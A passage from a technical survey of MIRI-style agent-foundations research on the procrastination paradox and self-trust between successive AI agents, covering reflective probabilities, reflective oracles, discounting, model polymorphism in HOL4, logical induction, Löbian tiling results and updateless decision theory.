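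2. If no agent after agent n presses, then agent n+1 waits, and by the rule P(Later(n+1)) ≥ 0.99. So the sentence "P(Later(n+1)) ≥ 0.99" has positive probability too.
3. By the second form of the reflection principle, that sentence is true.
4. Anyone who presses after agent n+1 also presses after agent n. So P(Later(n)) is at least as large as P(Later(n+1)), and hence at least 0.99.
5. This contradicts line 1. So agent n does not press, whatever n is.

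Every agent is at least 99% sure that somebody will press the button later, and nobody ever does. Line 3 has the same function as trust in the next theory had in the Procrastination Theorem, but no agent has to find a proof. Since 99% confidence is enough to cause the problem, requiring slightly less than certainty does not avoid it.

The probabilities also have the same pattern as an ω-inconsistent theory. If P(Later(n)) is strictly above 0.99, the first form of the principle makes it certain that agent n waits. If this holds for every agent, each has probability 0 of pressing, although the probability that somebody presses is above 0.99. This is impossible in an ordinary probability distribution over the ticks 0, 1, 2 and so on, because events that each have probability 0 would have probability 0 together. It is possible for P because most of its weight can be on nonstandard models, where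 the press happens after every ordinary tick.

#### A reflection principle that P cannot endorse

The principle describes P from outside. An agent that wanted to rely on a successor using P would do better if P itself gave the principle positive probability, because the agent could then assume the principle and reason from it. The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that this is impossible. One proof uses the sentence R, "P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle", and the sentence G, "my probability is less than 1".

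1. Suppose R is true. If P(G) were less than 1, reflection would make this certain. But G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", so G would have probability 1 after all. So R implies that P(G) = 1, and hence that G is false.
2. Now suppose only that R has positive probability. By line 1, "P(G) = 1" has positive probability, so by the second form it is true.
3. By line 1 again, the negation of G has positive probability, so P(G) is less than 1. This contradicts line 2.

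The comments on the post discuss whether a weaker principle, with a margin of error, would work better. P assigns probability 1 to each instance of one such version, but an agent would want a single sentence that covers all instances. One commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small margins. In another reply, a commenter sketched a possible argument and asked for someone to check it.

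Christiano's system therefore has its own obstacle to general self-trust. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent that uses ZFC from procrastination, but this obstacle does not protect the agents that use Christiano's system, because line 3 of the button argument requires only one instance of reflection at a time and the system provides every instance.

### Programs that consult an oracle

Reflective oracles grew out of Christiano's logic but deal with programs instead of sentences. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p, no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle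 can answer yes half of the time, so that the program outputs 1 half of the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. As with Christiano's P, self-reference causes no contradiction here because the answer is not fixed when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Jessica Taylor set up the button problem with such an oracle. Each agent compares its options by asking the oracle about programs that represent the outcomes. Let Bₙ be the program that outputs 1 if agent n or any later agent presses the button. Taylor defines it recursively, so that Bₙ outputs 1 if agent n presses or if Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1. Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. Otherwise it loses nothing by waiting, so it may press or wait.

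Running Bₙ₊₁ directly would start an endless chain of programs, so Bₙ uses the oracle and coin tosses to output 1 with the same probability that Bₙ₊₁ would. It first asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, then tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, Bₙ outputs the answer. If it lands tails, Bₙ asks about 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and repeats the procedure. Bₙ can therefore output 1 without any agent having pressed.

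Suppose Bₙ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. Then so does Bₙ₊₁, because anything that makes Bₙ₊₁ output 1 does the same for Bₙ. Agent n must therefore press, which makes Bₙ certain to output 1, a contradiction. So every Bₙ outputs 1 with probability 1, and no agent has to press. The oracle's answers are consistent even if every agent waits, because each answer about one agent's future is correct given the answer about the next agent's.

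The oracle case is weaker than Fallenstein's result in one way, because the agents may procrastinate but don't have to. It would also be consistent for every agent to press. Taylor notes that the proofs are similar but not quite parallel, since in Christiano's logic "somebody presses later" is a single sentence about all later ticks and needs no chain of definitions.

### Continuous utility as a remedy

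Fallenstein suggested supplying the base case that the agents' reasoning lacks by making their utility a *continuous* function of their actions, so that sufficiently late actions change it only slightly. Discounting has this effect. It had already helped the proof-based agents by turning their comparison of rewards into a Π1 sentence, but it works more directly with oracles.

Suppose pressing now is worth 1, and each tick of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Let vₙ be the value, measured from tick n, of what happens from then on. If everybody waits, then

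v₀ = 0.9 × v₁ = 0.81 × v₂ = 0.729 × v₃ = …

No value is greater than 1, so v₀ is at most 0.9, at most 0.81, and so on. These bounds approach 0, so v₀ must be 0. An agent that expects all later agents to wait therefore sees that waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, so it presses. Without discounting, the equation is v₀ = v₁ = v₂ = …, which allows every agent to expect a value of 1 from an endless wait. Taylor thought one could probably prove a general optimality result for continuous utilities, but the post does not prove one.

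The remedy has a drawback. Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone with a continuous utility function has to say yes. If each year counts for 0.1% less than the one before, a civilisation that dies after about 4,600 years has 99% of the value of an equally good one that never dies. A lower discount rate makes this period longer, but there is always some date after which the survival of everyone alive makes less than a 1% difference to the total value.

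Continuity also rules out more goals than Squark's requirement of semicontinuity. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to a history in which the crate is never damaged, and 0 to any history in which it is. The later the damage comes, the closer the history is to one without damage, but its value stays at 0. This utility function is semicontinuous but not continuous. The procrastination paradox does not affect agents that pursue this goal by proof, since it is a Π1 sentence.

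With an oracle, however, the same goal can go wrong in the opposite direction. Let Dₙ be the program that outputs 1 if the crate is damaged at tick n or later, defined step by step like Bₙ. If nothing ever damages the crate, each Dₙ outputs 1 exactly as often as Dₙ₊₁, and it is consistent for all of them to output 1 with certainty. An agent could be certain that the crate will be damaged whatever the agent does, and would have no reason to protect it. Continuity, the stronger requirement, prevents this mistake too, although it does so by making the agent care less about possible damage the later it comes.

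### How much trust is enough

Fallenstein and Soares say that the button reasoning does not depend on the details of how an AI works and requires only "a sufficient amount of trust" in its successor's reasoning. The kind of trust differs from case to case.

| What the agents reason with | The trust that lets them wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Theories that each trust the next | What the next theory proves is true | Nobody presses |
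| Probabilities that obey the reflection principle | If "P(φ) is at least 0.99" has positive probability, it is true | Nobody presses |
| A reflective oracle | The oracle's answer about the next agent's program is correct | Nobody need press |

This is good evidence that the paradox does not depend on formal proof. The agents in the last two rows never look for a proof, and the probabilistic agents don't even need certainty. The evidence would be stronger if the cases were less closely related. Reflective oracles derive from Christiano's logic, and both rely on fixed-point theorems to make self-reference consistent.

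Trust alone does not produce the paradox, though. The agents in Fallenstein's sound sequence trust their successors about Π1 sentences, and they do not procrastinate forever. Discounting lets them delegate even more of their decisions without that risk. The paradox requires an endless line of agents, a goal that is worth the same whenever they achieve it, and trust that extends to the claim that some agent will act at some unspecified time. Fallenstein and Soares's story already includes the first two conditions, so by "sufficient trust" they can only mean this last kind of trust.

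The graduate student's objection about practice remains open. No program can calculate Christiano's P or answer every question put to a reflective oracle, so neither model shows that a system that could actually be run would wait forever. One commenter on Taylor's post found the paradox hard to take seriously for the related reason that many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems that may never arise. The commenter's best explanation of why the paradox matters, credited to Fallenstein and Soares in *Vingean Reflection*, was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal model that misses this leaves out part of the human reasoning it should capture. That is a reason to distrust the models as accounts of good reasoning, but it does not show that a real system would share their fault. In a finite line of otherwise similar agents, the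 last one has nobody to leave the task to, so it presses the button.

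## Later designs for self-trusting agents, 2015 to 2026

By the end of 2014, MIRI had two designs in which an agent can approve an endless series of successors and never waits because it falsely believes one of them will act. Agents that reason in Tκ trust their successors up to a deadline, while agents that use Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence of theories trust only that the next theory is consistent. Later designs base trust on other grounds, and several of them again allow agents to wait forever.

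### Vingean reflection

In January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares published a review of the field titled *Vingean Reflection*, their term for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the argument that a model of such reasoning should respect the Vingean principle, which the standard model of a rational agent, an expected utility maximiser, does not. To value an option, that agent has to know what it will do later, so it must work out all its later choices before making the first. The review therefore concentrates on agents that use proofs, although it concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone. Fallenstein and Soares had given another reason for this focus the year before, when they wrote that a self-improving AI would probably use some kind of formal logic whenever it needed very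 high confidence in a property of its successor's source code.

The known designs already avoided the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which made it hard to state what was wrong with them. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report from a MIRI summer workshop, set three harder tests.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult calculation and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, that has finished the calculation and acted. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, so it could save time by copying its action. An agent in Tκ cannot do this because relying on the copy's proof lowers κ by one, and the copy acted at the same tick, so no later deadline makes up the loss. Agents in a descending sequence of theories trust the next theory but not their own, so they cannot imitate a copy either.

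In the notebook problem, an agent proves φ, writes it down, and finds the note a week later. It can conclude that it once proved φ, but not that φ is true. Weaver suggested letting the agent act on φ, □φ, □□φ and so on as if they were all the same. That makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't help with the copy, because the agent can't tell from watching the copy act how many layers of proof the copy used.

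The last test is whether an agent can leave itself running unchanged. An agent with a strict safety requirement has a reason to destroy itself if it cannot prove that its future behaviour will be safe. Herreshoff's agents can avoid this by rewriting themselves to use the next theory, but they would want to do so every time they examined their own code. Agents in Tκ pass, though Yudkowsky thought they failed in spirit, since they trust their later versions only because those versions come later.

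One commenter thought that an agent should fail the imitation test. If a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a, the agent concludes that a is safe, because it acts only on proofs, and takes it, whatever a is. The commenter wanted every decision to rest on a particular version of the agent that had done the checking itself. The workshop report then added the condition that the copy had not been imitating anyone. The commenter's demand resembles the missing base case in the button story, except that here the agents pass along the work of verification.

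### Model polymorphism, checked by machine

*Vingean Reflection* also describes model polymorphism, a version of the method with κ that is well suited to existing software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL).

Fallenstein and Kumar start by describing higher-order logic (HOL) inside HOL. They want to infer φ from "HOL proves φ", which by Gödel's theorem requires an assumption that HOL cannot prove. They assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. It is large enough to contain a model of HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in the model, and their software builds the model so that φ means the same inside it as outside.

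One such cardinal provides trust in plain HOL. Two, one larger than the other, provide trust in HOL with one cardinal assumed, and so on up. So far this is the ladder of theories again. The idea behind κ enters when the number of cardinals becomes a variable. Let LCA(t) say, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) say that the system v, and whatever updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. For any v, the program derives this principle:

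if HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system v₀ that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself completely, including the part that decides on replacements.

1. The designers verify everything in v₀ except its replacement mechanism, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. The mechanism installs v only with a HOL proof of "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)".
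3. By the principle, anything it installs satisfies LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).
4. Installing v uses up one update, so LCA(t+1) → Safe(t+1, v₀).
5. Together with line 1, this gives LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for every t.

Line 5 is the statement that v₀ requires of its replacements, so a replacement can have the same kind of mechanism. Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, but the replacement has one fewer update to account for, so the two changes cancel. The deadline and the value of κ cancel in the same way in Tκ.

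The method avoids Löb's theorem because HOL never infers φ from "HOL proves φ" without an extra assumption. It also removes some of the strangeness of κ. The designers could not safely tell an agent in Tκ that κ stood for any number, but here the sentence can safely include "for every t", because each case keeps its own assumption LCA(t), and HOL can't prove those assumptions when t is above zero. The designers still have to believe all of these assumptions, which follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an even larger kind of infinity that set theorists assume fairly often.

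HOL4 checked the reflection principles and the automation's output for each chosen predicate, using about 1,800 lines of program and 1,000 lines of proof script. It did not check an agent, and Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system for later. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), one motive was to find engineering difficulties that the theory alone would not reveal. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types. In the paper's example, if φ includes the type that is supposed to contain the model, the software generates an assumption that this type is smaller than itself.

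*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes a plan for a robot to rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. The robot would do this in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can inspect, build and reprogram one another. The project became an attempt to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from that goal. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that reaching it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the software the work would build on.

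Under model polymorphism, as under Tκ, a system that must prove that somebody will press the button cannot justify waiting on the grounds that its replacement will press it. But Safe(t, v) only forbids harm, so a system that does nothing except install harmless updates of itself satisfies it for every t.

### Beliefs that trust later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, returned to probabilities, and this time a computer can calculate them, though far too slowly for practical use. A logical inductor gives sentences prices between 0 and 1 and revises them each day as it thinks longer. The prices must not let any efficiently computable betting strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Demski and colleagues explain that the usual standard would be too strict. Classical arguments for the laws of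 probability imagine a bookmaker who sees every logical consequence of the bettor's beliefs, and no bettor with limited time to think can avoid losing to such a bookmaker.

The self-trust property compares the inductor's expectations on day n with its price for a sentence φ on some later day. Let I be 1 if the later price is clearly above p, 0 if it is at most p, and something in between within a narrow band just above p. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

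Eₙ(φ × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I) − εₙ,

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and the error εₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, among the cases where its later self will price φ above p, the inductor expects φ to be true at least a fraction p of the time. The sentence, the threshold and the later day can all change with n, as long as an efficient program generates them.

Löb's theorem does not apply here, because the inductor has only an expectation, correct up to an error, rather than a proof of "if I later believe φ, then φ". The narrow band also matters, because with a sharp threshold, sentences about their own prices would cause trouble, as they did for Christiano's P.

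This property is not enough for an agent, because it holds only in the long run and gives no date by which the error will be small. It also guarantees little in unlikely cases. If the inductor thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its later price will exceed p, an error of 0.01 is larger than the quantities the inequality compares. An agent guarding a crate may meet such a case early, when an inductor's beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues point out. An agent also has to compare actions, including ones it won't take. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto added conditions to logical induction that let them define one such agent, but Demski judged the result not very good in a later paper, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

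Self-trust also does not rule out procrastination. Suppose that each day's agent waits if its price for "somebody presses later" is at least 0.99, and that the price stays at 0.99 forever. Today's beliefs then agree with tomorrow's. Nobody presses the button, but no finite calculation contradicts the sentence, so a trader who bets against it never collects. The trader would collect if the theory proved that nobody will ever press, but a sound theory cannot prove this, because the price would then fall and an agent would press. Self-trust does not imply procrastination, and whether a particular agent procrastinates would depend on its early beliefs and its rule for acting.

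### Löb's theorem as a tool

Löb's theorem can also supply proofs that an agent needs. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), the LessWrong contributor cousin_it tried this on a problem simpler than Fallenstein's game. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those accept does too, and so on. X may consult an oracle for provability in PA.

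A program that accepts Y when PA proves Y a winner can't accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. The post's first proposed fix is a program X that accepts Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". This program accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program.

1. Suppose X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is a winner.
2. "X accepts Y" means that PA proves the sentence "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". So line 1 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is that sentence.
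3. PA can carry out line 1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and X accepts Y.

The improved program counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Line 1 no longer works, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n steps. This is one step short of what φ now requires, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

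X still accepts itself, because it cannot lose in fewer steps than itself. To show that X wins, we have to assume from outside PA that what PA proves is true. X says yes to chocolate, so it does not lose in one step. Then no Y it accepts loses in one step, so X does not lose in two, and so on for every number of steps. Wei Dai proposed another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. cousin_it found a program that passes the first rule but not the second.

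James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, took up the same problem and changed what the program has to prove. His program shows only that each successor will arrive with a proof, not that all its successors will accept chocolate. A program is certified if it says yes to chocolate and, for every Y it accepts, the theory T proves that Y is certified. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma allows it.

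Payor's program answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves Y certified. To be certified itself, the program must accept Y only when T proves Y certified, which its rule guarantees. T therefore proves the program certified, so the program accepts itself.

The definition looks similar to the failed criterion under which an action was acceptable if T proved it acceptable, but it also requires the program to answer yes to chocolate. T therefore cannot infer that Y is certified from "T proves Y certified", and Löb's theorem doesn't certify every program.

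Löb's theorem helps show that the new rule is no narrower than the old one. Call a program good if every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it says yes to chocolate. Let S be the sentence "whenever T proves a program good, T proves it certified". The following reconstruction of Payor's sketch shows that T proves S, assuming that T can verify any acceptance that takes place.

1. Suppose T proves S, and suppose T also proves that X is good.
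2. Then T proves that X says yes to chocolate. If X accepts Y, T can verify this and so prove that Y is good. T can prove this whole sentence about itself.
3. Since T proves S, it can also conclude that it proves Y certified.
4. So T proves that X meets the definition of "certified".
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if T proves S, then S holds. T can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem T proves S.

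A reader worried that many properties might satisfy the circular definition, and that programs built on different ones would not trust each other. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all these properties provably equivalent.

Someone reasoning from outside the program can conclude that certified programs are good if T is sound. The program itself can't, and Payor says he has not given it trust in its own theory. For instance, it rejects a program that looks for a proof that *a proof exists* that its successor is good, because the layers of proof are in the wrong place. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

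In the comments, a reader suggested accepting successors with a tiny chance of failure, as long as that chance shrank fast enough from one successor to the next that the whole line would almost certainly be safe. Payor asked why one should trust the probabilities. Logical induction was the best computable answer he knew, but it still allows a finite amount of error, and he could not see how to rule out errors on the questions that mattered.

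Such shortcuts also depend on the order in which the agents search for proofs. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the agents all use PA and look in a fixed order for proofs about continuing, quitting or exploding. If the next agent first looks for a proof in favour of exploding, the present agent cannot rule out that it will find one, because ruling this out would mean proving in PA that PA is consistent.

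Endless postponement does not arise in the chocolate problem, because refusing chocolate is a failure that shows up after finitely many steps. It becomes possible with a small change to Payor's definition, under which an agent at the button is certified if it presses, or if it hands over to an agent that T proves certified. A program that never presses and always hands over to itself is then certified exactly when T proves it certified, and T can prove this equivalence from the source code. The statement that the program is certified is therefore Henkin's sentence from 1952, which is provable by Löb's theorem. T certifies the program, so every agent in the line has a valid certificate even though none of them presses the button.

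### Expected utility in place of proof

In March 2025, *Understanding Trust* gave tiling theorems for agents that do not search for proofs. Demski and his colleagues say that one version of an agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. The simplest agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, such an agent refuses because it gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the agent would want to modify its later self.

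Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, chooses the action that would have looked best before the observation, so it pays. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Its tiling theorem has a two-line proof. Any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, and in a "fair" environment only outward behaviour matters. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But an agent that decides everything in one calculation leaves nothing for its later versions to think about, so this result does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

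UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which can go wrong. Suppose it must pick a button twice and remembers nothing in between. Green twice pays $10, red twice pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it picks red. Such an agent would gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore needs stronger assumptions:

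- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as giving that response anyway.
- If the agent knows only that it will choose the best response in a pair of choices, it expects at least as much as from the best pair it could name.
- The best response to one observation remains the best when the agent also responds as well as it can to the other.
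- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result.

Forcing a response is then worth no more than forcing the best one, which is worth no more than leaving the choice to the rule. So the agent does not interfere with its later self. It trusts its own decision rule, and Löb's theorem does not apply because the agent never has to infer that a statement is true from a proof of it. The argument depends most on the third assumption. Demski and his colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this nearly violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like Christiano's probabilities or logical induction.

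The paper's four theorems are about whether an agent wants to modify itself, and they leave open whether it ever gets anything done. The paper assumes away self-modifications that loop without settling on a policy, but over an infinite horizon an agent can still procrastinate without modifying itself. Suppose that pressing a button once is worth 1, however late, and never pressing it is worth 0. Suppose also that a UDT 1.0 agent has not worked out how it will break ties, and gives itself an independent 50% chance of pressing at each tick. It is then certain that it will press eventually, even if it waits now, so it values pressing and waiting equally at 1. If its tie-breaking rule in fact favours waiting, it waits at every tick.

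All five assumptions can hold in this example if the agent always breaks the same tie in the same way. It expects 1 from every option, so no self-modification looks better, and the theorem's conclusion that it will not modify itself is correct. The agent's probabilities are ordinary and do not need the nonstandard models that Christiano's system used, but they are wrong about the agent.

Discounting again helps. If each tick of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.9, waiting at the first tick is worth 0.45 + 0.2025 + …, or about 0.82, while pressing is worth 1. An agent using UDT 1.1 presses even without discounting, because it compares whole policies, and never pressing is worth 0. But suppose time is infinite and a press gains a little value with every tick of delay, approaching but never reaching 1. Then any policy that presses can be improved by waiting one more tick, so there is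 no best policy and UDT 1.1 gives no answer.

Demski and his colleagues expect an infinite future to limit later versions of their theorems. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

### Growing a theory, and limits on descending ones

Some recent work lets a theory grow while an outside checker stays fixed. *climber*, a project in the package index of the proof assistant Lean, starts with a weak theory and accepts new axiom schemas one at a time. In the full version, a language model proposes each schema with a proof that it is sound, and a small program checks the proof in a separate, fixed language. The growing theory therefore never has to prove its own soundness, which Löb's theorem would prevent. But the fixed language cannot prove its own soundness either,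 and this limits how strong the theory can become. The system only accumulates axioms, so it has no task to put off, but an agent that used its theories to judge successors would need one of the other designs.

Logicians have meanwhile returned to infinite descending sequences of theories. In December 2025 Łełyk and Walsh started from the result that no computer can list an infinite sequence of reasonably strong, 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. A 2-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 sentence, so this result fits what the button argument showed by other means. They ask which sequences become possible when no computer can list them, a question that Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov had raised independently. The answer depends on how hard the sequence is to define, how much soundness each theory must prove of the next, and how the theories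 are presented. The original result still applies to an agent that has to compute its successor's axioms.
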